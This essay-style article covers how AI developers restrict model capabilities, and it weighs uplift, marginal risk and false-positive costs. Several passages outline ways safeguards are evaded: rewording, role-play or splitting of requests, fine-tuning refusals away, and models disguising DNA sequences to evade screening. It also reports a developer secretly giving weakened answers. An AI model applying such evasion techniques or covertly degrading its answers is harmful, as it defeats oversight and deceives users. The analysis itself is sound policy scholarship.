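# Deliberate capability restrictions in AI systems and the timing of safeguards

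## What counts as a deliberate restriction

A capability restriction is a deliberate limit that a developer places on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or will do, for its users. The companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply most of these limits to biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks and, more recently, the building of advanced AI. It is hard to decide what to restrict because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. A biologist working on a vaccine and someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous may ask many of the same questions.

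Developers justify restrictions by the harm they expect to prevent, often using the terms "uplift" and "marginal risk". Uplift is the help a system gives a malicious user beyond what that person could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing tools and sources. Some supporters of restriction also claim that limits are easier to set early than late. "Early" may refer to a model's training, a product's commercial life or the life of a whole technology, and the claim could hold for some of these but not others.

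### From training data to a running service

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training means adjusting them. Whatever the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the development of such a system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but no settled habits about which requests to answer. Developers instill those habits in post-training by showing the model examples of good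 responses and rewarding it for responses that people, or other AI systems, rate well. Many developers add mid-training between pretraining and post-training, in which they train the model further on selected data such as code or scientific papers. The report does not list mid-training as a separate stage.

In the stage that Bengio and colleagues call system integration, developers combine one or more models with other software to make a product. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. The next stage is deployment, when people start using the system, and the last is monitoring and updates.

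Developers can add a limit at any of these points, and where they add it determines what it changes. Removing virology papers from the training data affects what the network learns, while a filter in front of the finished model leaves the network unchanged.

### Four kinds of restriction

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, sorted safeguards into five categories in its June 2025 report *Frontier Mitigations*. Four of them correspond to restrictions on what users can get from a model.

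| Restriction | What the developer changes | Usual stage | The Forum's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | What the model learns | Data curation, before training | Capability limitation |
| Refusal training | Which requests the model declines | Post-training | Behavioral alignment |
| Safety classifier | Which requests and answers get through | System integration | Detection and intervention |
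| Trusted access | Who may ask | Deployment | Access control |

The remaining category, supporting ecosystem mitigations, covers help that developers give to other people's defenses, such as better screening of DNA orders, and does not restrict any model. The Forum's term "capability limitation" is easy to confuse with "capability restriction". The Forum's term covers only methods that change what the model knows or can do, while "capability restriction" in the broad sense covers every row of the table.

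According to the Forum, its members usually decide on safeguards after testing. A developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards, and then checks whether a new model has reached it. The Forum is describing its own members, so its report is weak evidence of how carefully they do this. Its account of the methods' weaknesses is more credible, because the companies had little reason to exaggerate them.

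In data filtering, the developer uses keyword lists and automated classifiers to find and remove training documents on a chosen subject so that the model does not learn it. The two main difficulties the Forum sees are that removing everything relevant to pathogens would also remove what a model needs for vaccine work, and that a model can reassemble a dangerous ability from innocuous parts, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimization techniques. Users can also supply the missing material themselves by pasting it into a conversation or training the model further. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to sort text on this scale, in many languages, when the harmfulness of a passage often depends on its context.

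The Forum groups two less settled methods with filtering. Unlearning changes a trained model to suppress or remove knowledge, but retraining on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, could in principle produce a specialist model that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks knowledge of weapons. The developer would then need a separate model for each line of work. In 2025 the Forum reported that developers relied more heavily on safeguards that operate after deployment. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) still describes current approaches as largely post hoc.

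Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. During post-training, developers show the model examples of requests to decline, with suitable replies, and reward it for handling new ones the same way. The Forum concedes that this training modifies surface behavior "without altering underlying model capabilities." Because the model keeps the underlying knowledge, people have found ways to extract it.

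A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system that gets past its safeguards. The attacker doesn't modify the model but rewords the request, for example by translating it into a language that is scarce in the training data, framing it as a scene in a play, or splitting it into steps that each look innocent. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 period, notes that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures. Defenses have improved since then, but Bengio and colleagues cite a crowdsourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

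Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Developers use it to instill refusals, and anyone else who can fine-tune the model can use it to remove them. The Forum says that removing them sometimes requires only dozens of harmful examples.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those in a restricted area, even if the main model could and would respond. Some classifiers are general language models instructed to look for harmful content, and others are trained specifically for this. A third type, the probe, uses less computing power and reads the main model's internal activity as it computes. When a classifier detects restricted content, the system can withhold the answer, end the session, alert a human reviewer or pass the request to a less capable model, known as a fallback. Classifiers take computing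 power and can slow responses. Attackers sometimes evade them by splitting a task across several harmless-looking requests or several accounts.

Safeguards also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier produces many of them. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or roughly a hundred false positives for each harmful request stopped. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive, but then more harmful requests get through. A developer more worried about missing harmful requests will leave a safety margin, setting the classifier to block a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get past. Refusal training has the same problem, called over-refusal,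 and the Forum mentions models that became too cautious to answer ordinary medical questions.

Trusted access gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. The Forum's example is a verified medical researcher who needs to discuss pathogen characteristics for vaccine development. The developer has to check identities, decide which purposes qualify and watch for misuse of the privileged accounts, which reduces users' privacy and convenience somewhat. The scheme also requires a restriction that the developer can lift, such as a classifier that can be switched off for one hospital. If the model never acquired the knowledge the hospital needs, the developer has to supply the material some other way or train a second model.

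Capability, willingness and access can vary separately, and a test score may reflect any of them. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model cannot hack, that it refuses to, or that a classifier blocked the question before it reached the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, therefore reports some results with the safeguards off, to measure underlying capability, and others with them on, to measure what the public gets.

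### Limits on skills and limits on content

Some deliberate restrictions are content limits, which block a kind of output, such as sexual images of real people, regardless of the skill needed to produce it. One way to distinguish a content limit from a restriction on a dangerous skill is to ask whether the output would still do harm if it were badly made. A clumsy fake nude can still humiliate the person it depicts, while botched instructions for making a nerve agent are of little use to a poisoner.

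Developers use some of the same methods for capability restrictions and content limits. Clifford notes that OpenAI removed sexual and violent content from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 3, which is data filtering used to limit content. But the methods may not work equally well for both. Experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggest that filtering has trouble giving lasting protection against behaviors that do not depend on precise information, and a model can be abusive without specialist knowledge.

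The arguments for restricting dangerous capabilities also differ from those for limiting content. Uplift and marginal risk are natural measures for a weapons protocol because the concern is how much closer the system brings someone to a harmful act, but they fit poorly when an image's existence is itself the harm. The Forum's classification covers only severe dangers from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behavior, so applying its findings about what works to content limits requires some care.

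### Hosted models and downloaded models

How long a restriction lasts depends heavily on who holds the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may take without conditions. The important distinction for restrictions is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls, and users send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

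The developer of a hosted model can correct it after release by retraining it, adjusting a classifier, closing an account or withdrawing the whole service. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after their launch in June 2026 and later restored it. Such a change reaches every user at once because they all depend on the same service.

Nobody can withdraw or replace every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers. But anyone who saved the file still has it and can pass it on. The developer may publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

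The four kinds of restriction also differ in how well they hold up once people can download the model. A classifier is separate from the weights, so whoever runs the model can leave it off. Clifford says such filters can be disabled with a few lines of code. Refusal training is part of the weights and is downloaded with them, but Clifford cites a study that undid it in several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200. Trusted access can't limit who uses the model once the weights are public. Data filtering holds up better because the weights lack the knowledge that was filtered out, and Bengio and colleagues consider it a promising way to make open-weight models resist tampering. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has fewer kinds of restriction to choose from and has to choose before release.

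### Hard cases

A model counts as restricted when its developer limits a capability on purpose. A model that is bad at chemistry because its developer had little chemistry text or little money is not restricted. If the developer had removed the same text to keep the model from helping with weapons, the model would count as restricted, even though its test scores might be identical. Classifying a model therefore requires knowing what the developer did and why, and the reasons are often mixed. Bengio and colleagues list duplicates, copyright violations, private information and dangerous knowledge among the things developers try to remove from training data, and a filter built for one of these purposes can accidentally weaken an unrelated skill. An accidental loss is not a restriction, but the case is borderline if the developer notices the loss and decides to leave it in place.

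A model that has the answer but gives a worse one is restricted if its developer arranged this on purpose, and such a restriction can be open. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method introduced with GPT-5. The method penalizes responses that break OpenAI's safety rules, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining responses for being helpful. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the battery type, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework charge. The older model o3, which had been through refusal training, took the request as benign and supplied the figures. GPT-5 openly withheld them, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to help with a checklist for suppliers. In OpenAI's own tests, the new method made the model both safer and more helpful than o3.

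*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model, at launch, gave users deliberately weakened answers, without notifying them, to certain requests about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours, researchers objected that a tool should either do what a person asks or make clear that it will not. The company apologized and switched to a visible fallback. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore takes time to make robust, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

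A limit counts as a capability restriction whether it is disclosed or hidden. If the limit is hidden, a user who runs into a false positive cannot know there is anything to complain about, and an outside tester cannot distinguish a restricted model from a weak one.

A developer can also release one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards, and the same is true of the current versions. In such cases the restriction belongs to the product, so one can say whether "the model" is restricted only after specifying the product and the customer.

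Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) observe in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that deployed safeguards differ between users only outside the model's weights. They tested a way to switch abilities on and off for particular users within one set of weights. Suppression mostly held when they combined several limits, but the effect on the model's usefulness was less predictable. Settings that were harmless alone could together damage its fluency and the abilities it was supposed to keep.

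The last case is a downloadable model whose license forbids some uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience project released with its weights, data and code but with restrictions on use. The license limits what people may lawfully do, but someone who ignores it gets the same answers as someone who obeys it. It is therefore not a capability restriction, even if it deters companies that worry about lawsuits. A developer that hosts its model can turn the same sort of rule into a restriction. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The classifiers that screen for work on frontier AI development enforce part of that prohibition, including against customers who would have ignored the terms.

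## The argument for restricting, premise by premise

A developer that limits its model takes something away from honest users now in order to prevent a harm that may never happen. The argument for doing this rests on five premises:

1. The model gives a malicious user real uplift.
2. The harm could be grave or irreversible.
3. The developer is well placed to prevent it.
4. The restriction stops more harm than it costs in lost use.
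5. The same help is not freely available elsewhere.

Anthropic appealed to most of these premises in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to explain why it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Uplift and availability overlap by definition, but uplift trials usually compare a model with an internet search, while arguments about availability mostly compare it with other AI models.

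### Marginal risk

The usual way of reasoning about both comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes judging the marginal risk of open-weight models against existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a six-step method from computer security to assess the risks of open models. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst next describes the risk that exists without open models and the defenses already in place, and then looks for evidence of what the models add to that risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend against the added risk and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps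 and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study might still be right about the danger, but it could not by itself show that open models had increased it. For example, a language model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people could also find such information on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no way to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and that it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

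Its findings also go out of date. One finding, from February 2024, was that the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security holes in other software) was low, partly because attackers already had good tools for it. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of such holes. Mythos 5 is a hosted model and the 2024 finding concerned open models, but anyone relying on it now would need to redo the analysis.

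### Real uplift

Researchers measure uplift much as medical researchers measure a drug's effect, by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with or without a model and comparing the results. The design also works outside biology. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without.

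Early biology trials found little gain from using language models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4 over internet access. A RAND exercise in which teams planned attacks found no significant difference either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists 15 teams in that exercise and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time.

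Newer models give novices large gains in biology done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a technical background did the programming tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

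Critics of the uplift premise reply that answering questions is not the same as making a virus. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) points out that a model that can spot errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All participants had the internet, and 77 of them also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers set goals but supplied no protocols, and participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing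 cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even if they did not finish. But both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

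The trial therefore rules out a very large effect from mid-2025 models but not a moderate one. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models handle dangerous biology requests, notes that the trial had limited power to detect uplift because so many people in both groups failed.

There is also a dispute about why they failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only by doing laboratory work. If that is the obstacle, better models may not remove it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another cause. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the rest seemed to lack hands-on skill. But the notebooks showed that many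 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both a workable choice of pieces and a workable method, so the success rate for the laboratory work itself could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues blame much of this on bad advice from the models, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both they and Rodriguez and colleagues write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The reanalysis is not a new trial, and it acknowledges that people who chose the wrong DNA might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, it undercuts any confident claim that inexperience will stop novices.

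Novices may not be the most important group. Trained people with money and equipment need less help, but a model that saves them months could matter more than one that teaches a beginner to grow cells. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It put the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgment was less clear than for earlier models. For this group, the main evidence for the premise is a developer's assessment of its own product.

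### Grave or irreversible harm

Someone who has a correct answer from a chatbot still has to obtain materials, do the work, avoid detection and release the result. Most attempts would presumably fail at each step. Skeptics can fairly say that a long enough series of possible events connects almost any technology to a catastrophe, and that a developer who reasons this way has no obvious place to stop.

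Supporters of restriction reply that restricting too much is easier to undo than restricting too little, because a company can loosen a classifier later but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. Malicious users also exist. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

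This asymmetry is partial, because the death of a patient while a drug is delayed is also irreversible. It also applies to only some of what developers restrict. A contagious pathogen could kill people far from where it was released, whereas most poisons harm only the people directly exposed to them. A developer that blocks questions about toxicology therefore needs a reason other than the argument about pandemics.

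### The developer's position

The developer of a hosted model can see a request before the answer goes out, which no laboratory supplier or police force can, and it can act on what it sees. Anthropic says that in the cases in its September report, it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

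However, the developer sees only text. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company found scientists who had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One had asked Claude for help with a grant application to experiment on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, but an honest virologist might write much the same application. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the researchers or their institutions, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do.

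Critics also argue that there are better places to intervene. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack and that interventions at later steps may be stronger. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and they deal with a physical product and a delivery address.

But AI models may weaken that defense too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test in which models try to disguise DNA sequences so that screening software misses them but the originals can still be reconstructed. The developer's model, Beam, averaged 27.9%, and the best of the 13 open-weight models in the comparison, Kimi K3, averaged 46.2%. The test used ten sequences and no real orders, so the scores are weak evidence of how well commercial screening would work. They do suggest that screening and model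 restrictions are not simple substitutes, since an unrestricted model could help a buyer get past screening. That supports using both, but it doesn't show that the developer should bear more of the burden.

### Harm stopped and use lost

In biology, dangerous knowledge is often also useful, so restricting it can hinder beneficial work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom. Anthropic recounts that scientists doing this work isolated toxic components that make human blood pressure crash.

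A rule against helping people grow dangerous pathogens would block vaccine makers, and a rule against helping them isolate toxins would have blocked the work on captopril. A rule based on purpose would allow both, but a classifier has little evidence of purpose beyond the user's own account, and people planning harm can lie. Developers could instead allow textbook explanations and block working protocols. That would serve students but not professionals, who already know the textbook material and need the protocols. In practice, developers accept a safety margin, which means blocking some legitimate requests.

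The rarer malicious requests are, the more harmless requests a classifier blocks for each malicious one it stops. Suppose people send a model 10 million biology requests, 10 of them malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. On average, it would stop 9.5 malicious requests and block about 200,000 harmless ones, or roughly 21,000 for every malicious request it stops.

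To justify that, the harm averted has to outweigh 21,000 wrong blocks:

p × H × (1 − q) > 21,000 × c

Here H is the size of the harm, p is the chance that answering a malicious request would lead to it, q is the chance that the blocked person gets the same help elsewhere, and c is the loss caused by one wrong block. If nobody can get the help elsewhere (q = 0), the break-even points are as follows.

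| Cost of one wrong block | Expected harm needed per malicious request stopped | Chance needed if the harm is $100 million | Chance needed if the harm is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $21,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 480,000 |
| $50 | $1.05 million | 1 in 95 | 1 in 9,500 |

A block might cost $1 if the user gets a slightly worse answer from a fallback model, or $50 if they lose an hour of work. For a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, blocking would be worth it even at $50 if about one malicious request in a million would have led to the pandemic. For a poisoning that did $5 million of damage, more than one in five malicious requests would have had to succeed. A filter this broad is therefore fairly easy to justify for mass-casualty weapons but hard to justify for much smaller harms.

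The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With 100 malicious requests instead of 10, the ratio falls to about 2,100 to one. Anthropic reported an 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks after it refined Fable 5's filter. A cut of that size would lower the 2% in the example to 0.3% and the original ratio to about 3,200 to one. Attackers can also reword their requests. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. But a weapons project would probably need many answers, and the classifier has a chance to catch each request.

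Measured rates of wrong refusal vary, but 2% is plausible. Reflection AI tested Beam on *BioTIER*, which has 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 benign ones it should answer. Beam relied on training in this test, with no separate classifier. It refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and failed to answer 2.8% of the benign ones. The rate on everyday questions may be lower, because the benign set includes safe questions on sensitive subjects, chosen to provoke needless refusals.

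The most serious objection to broad filters may be that they burden some users more than averages suggest. The people whose questions look most dangerous include those who develop vaccines and diagnose infections. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about a method for selectively breaking open human cells in patient samples so that laboratories can look for microbes' DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models all answered, and the molecular biologist who had written the question gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5 75%. This was one question graded by one person, but the refusal is hard to defend. Anthropic itself says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

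Anthropic replies that users would not otherwise have had an unrestricted Fable 5. The company says it would have withheld the model from everyone, including programmers, for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. The fallback to a less capable model also makes each wrong block less harmful. This reply is good but limited, because the company itself decided which alternatives to consider. It is also less convincing for a researcher who needs precisely the ability that the fallback model lacks, and who must do without it until they get trusted access.

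### Help from elsewhere

In the formula, a restriction is less valuable when the people it blocks can easily get the same help elsewhere, such as from a rival company's model or an open-weight model. If nine in ten of them would do so, the harm at stake has to be ten times as large to justify the same number of wrong blocks.

Solid evidence supports the objection. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist, even when the experts answer only questions in their own specialty. Most of these models also refused few of the high-risk requests in *BioTIER*.

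Supporters of restriction can answer that the strongest hosted models are more capable than the open ones, and that a restriction keeps this extra capability from malicious actors. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they "could not find anywhere else." Open models may contain a great deal of virology knowledge, and the best hosted model could still help a weapons program more. But this answer holds only until an open model matches the restricted one. After that, the restriction burdens honest users as much as before while protecting against less.

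Reflection AI instead uses marginal risk to justify releasing a model's weights. It said it aimed to ensure that Beam did "not introduce risk beyond what is already in the ecosystem", and it used comparable open models as the baseline. In one trial, 20 people with no scientific background had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. A specialist scored the plans. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median in both groups was zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

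Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion because it only compared the two models with each other. Without a group that used the internet alone, it couldn't measure what either model adds to a search engine. The outlier also deserves more attention than a median gives it. If only a handful of users are malicious, the rare person who gets a lot out of a model may matter more than the eight or nine in ten who get nothing.

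If every developer uses only the latest open release as its baseline, the total risk could grow substantially over a series of releases even if each one adds little. Beam was no more helpful than its baseline in this trial, so the problem does not arise there, but it would for a model slightly stronger than every open one before it.

### When the output is the harm

Several premises change when the restriction is a content limit. When a model generates sexual images of real people without their consent, the output is itself the harm, so the second premise does not depend on many further steps.

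Kapoor and colleagues analyzed this case in 2024 alongside automated vulnerability detection and reached the opposite conclusion about it, that open models already posed considerable marginal risk. People had used Photoshop for this purpose for years, and a Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Open image models provided uplift more by making such images easier to produce, and in greater volume, than by supplying knowledge. Someone could tailor a model to a specific person, and people with no skill could then use it easily.

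A filter on sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them also seems to block less legitimate use for each abusive request it stops. Few people have a legitimate need for such images, although a classifier cannot detect consent, just as it cannot detect a biologist's intentions. Requests for these images are also probably much more common than requests for help with weapons. If the same illustrative classifier screened 10 million requests to an image generator, and one in a thousand were abusive, it would stop 9,500 abusive requests and wrongly block about 200,000 others. That is about 21 wrongly blocked requests for each abusive one stopped, compared with 21,000 in the earlier example. The filter can therefore be justified even if each image does far less harm than a catastrophe would.

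Availability elsewhere also matters less for fake nudes than for weapons protocols. A model that repeats an already public protocol adds little further harm, but every new fake nude is a new violation, even if many other tools could have made it. A developer can also decline to produce such an image simply because it does not want to be the one who injures the person shown, and that reason is just as strong when others would produce the image.

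A company's refusal still achieves less when other models are easily available. Image models that can make these images run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. A determined abuser will find one, so a single company's refusal does not protect the victim. Refusal helps mainly against people who would not bother to look for another model. For the others, Kapoor and colleagues put more hope in action against the distribution of the images and of models built specially to make them, which falls mostly to online platforms and the law.

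## Why companies adopt limits in practice

The five premises concern the public's interest in a restriction. A company deciding whether to adopt one also has to consider customers, competitors, regulators and investors, and a single filter can serve several of these interests. Companies seldom publish their internal discussions of these decisions, so outsiders have to infer motives from safety policies, launch documents and how a company acts when a limit becomes expensive or unpopular.

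### Preventing misuse

The desire to prevent misuse is easiest to document in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security holes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company at first considered such models too dangerous to release. It gave Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity professionals, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could strengthen their defenses.

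Anthropic gave Mythos 5 crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into attacks. It produced a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had some access to them.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so Anthropic had to keep the public from using the model's hacking ability. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained classifier, which decides whether to block it. On one hacking test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They also interfered with ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, they interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and the model scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. A company that cared only about sales would be reluctant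 to accept a lower score on a well-known coding test, but it might do so to avoid a scandal that would hurt sales.

### Promises in safety policies

Many developers have published policies explaining how they will test models for severe risks and respond to any they find. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which evaluates advanced models, compares twelve of these policies. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models, and nine set capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI, for example, defines two capability levels. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a model that reaches "Critical" even during development.

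Anthropic's biology limits show how such a promise can lead to a restriction. A model reaches the company's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic could not be fully sure whether Mythos 5 had reached this threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. That meant running classifiers on live traffic, vetting anyone exempted from them, paying outsiders to find jailbreaks and protecting the weights from theft.

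The next threshold, CB-2, is for models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below this threshold but still added classifiers to Fable 5 that block advanced biology research. The company's promise explains the older safeguards, but its thresholds did not require the new ones.

These policies also differ in how they measure marginal risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that a rival has released. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which makes that excuse easier to use.

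Companies can also withdraw their promises. All twelve policies allow for revision, and in December 2025 eight of them, including Anthropic's, had conditions for halting development. Two months later, Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to stop developing models if they outpaced its safety procedures. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That may be true, but then competition can weaken a voluntary promise when it is hardest to keep.

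### Legal duties

Laws have begun to make some of these promises compulsory. The Paypers summarized the main duties in California and New York in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR quotes the relevant parts of the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements for large developers |
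|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; applies above $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
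| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary; applies to companies that sign | For each systemic risk, define measurable tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached |

California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use, but lets them choose those thresholds. A company could meet that requirement and still sell a model that writes exploits, as long as it had published how it would assess and handle the danger and then did so. The law does give published promises more force, since breaking one can now be illegal as well as embarrassing, but this may also tempt companies to promise less.

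Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the California law and the EU code, which divides cyberattack risk into two tiers. Tier 1 models can help with known kinds of attack but need people to carry out a large operation, while Tier 2 models can run whole operations by themselves and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 and said it had chosen to add the blocks on hacking because the test results were so strong. Legal compliance therefore doesn't explain those blocks well.

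### Liability and reputation

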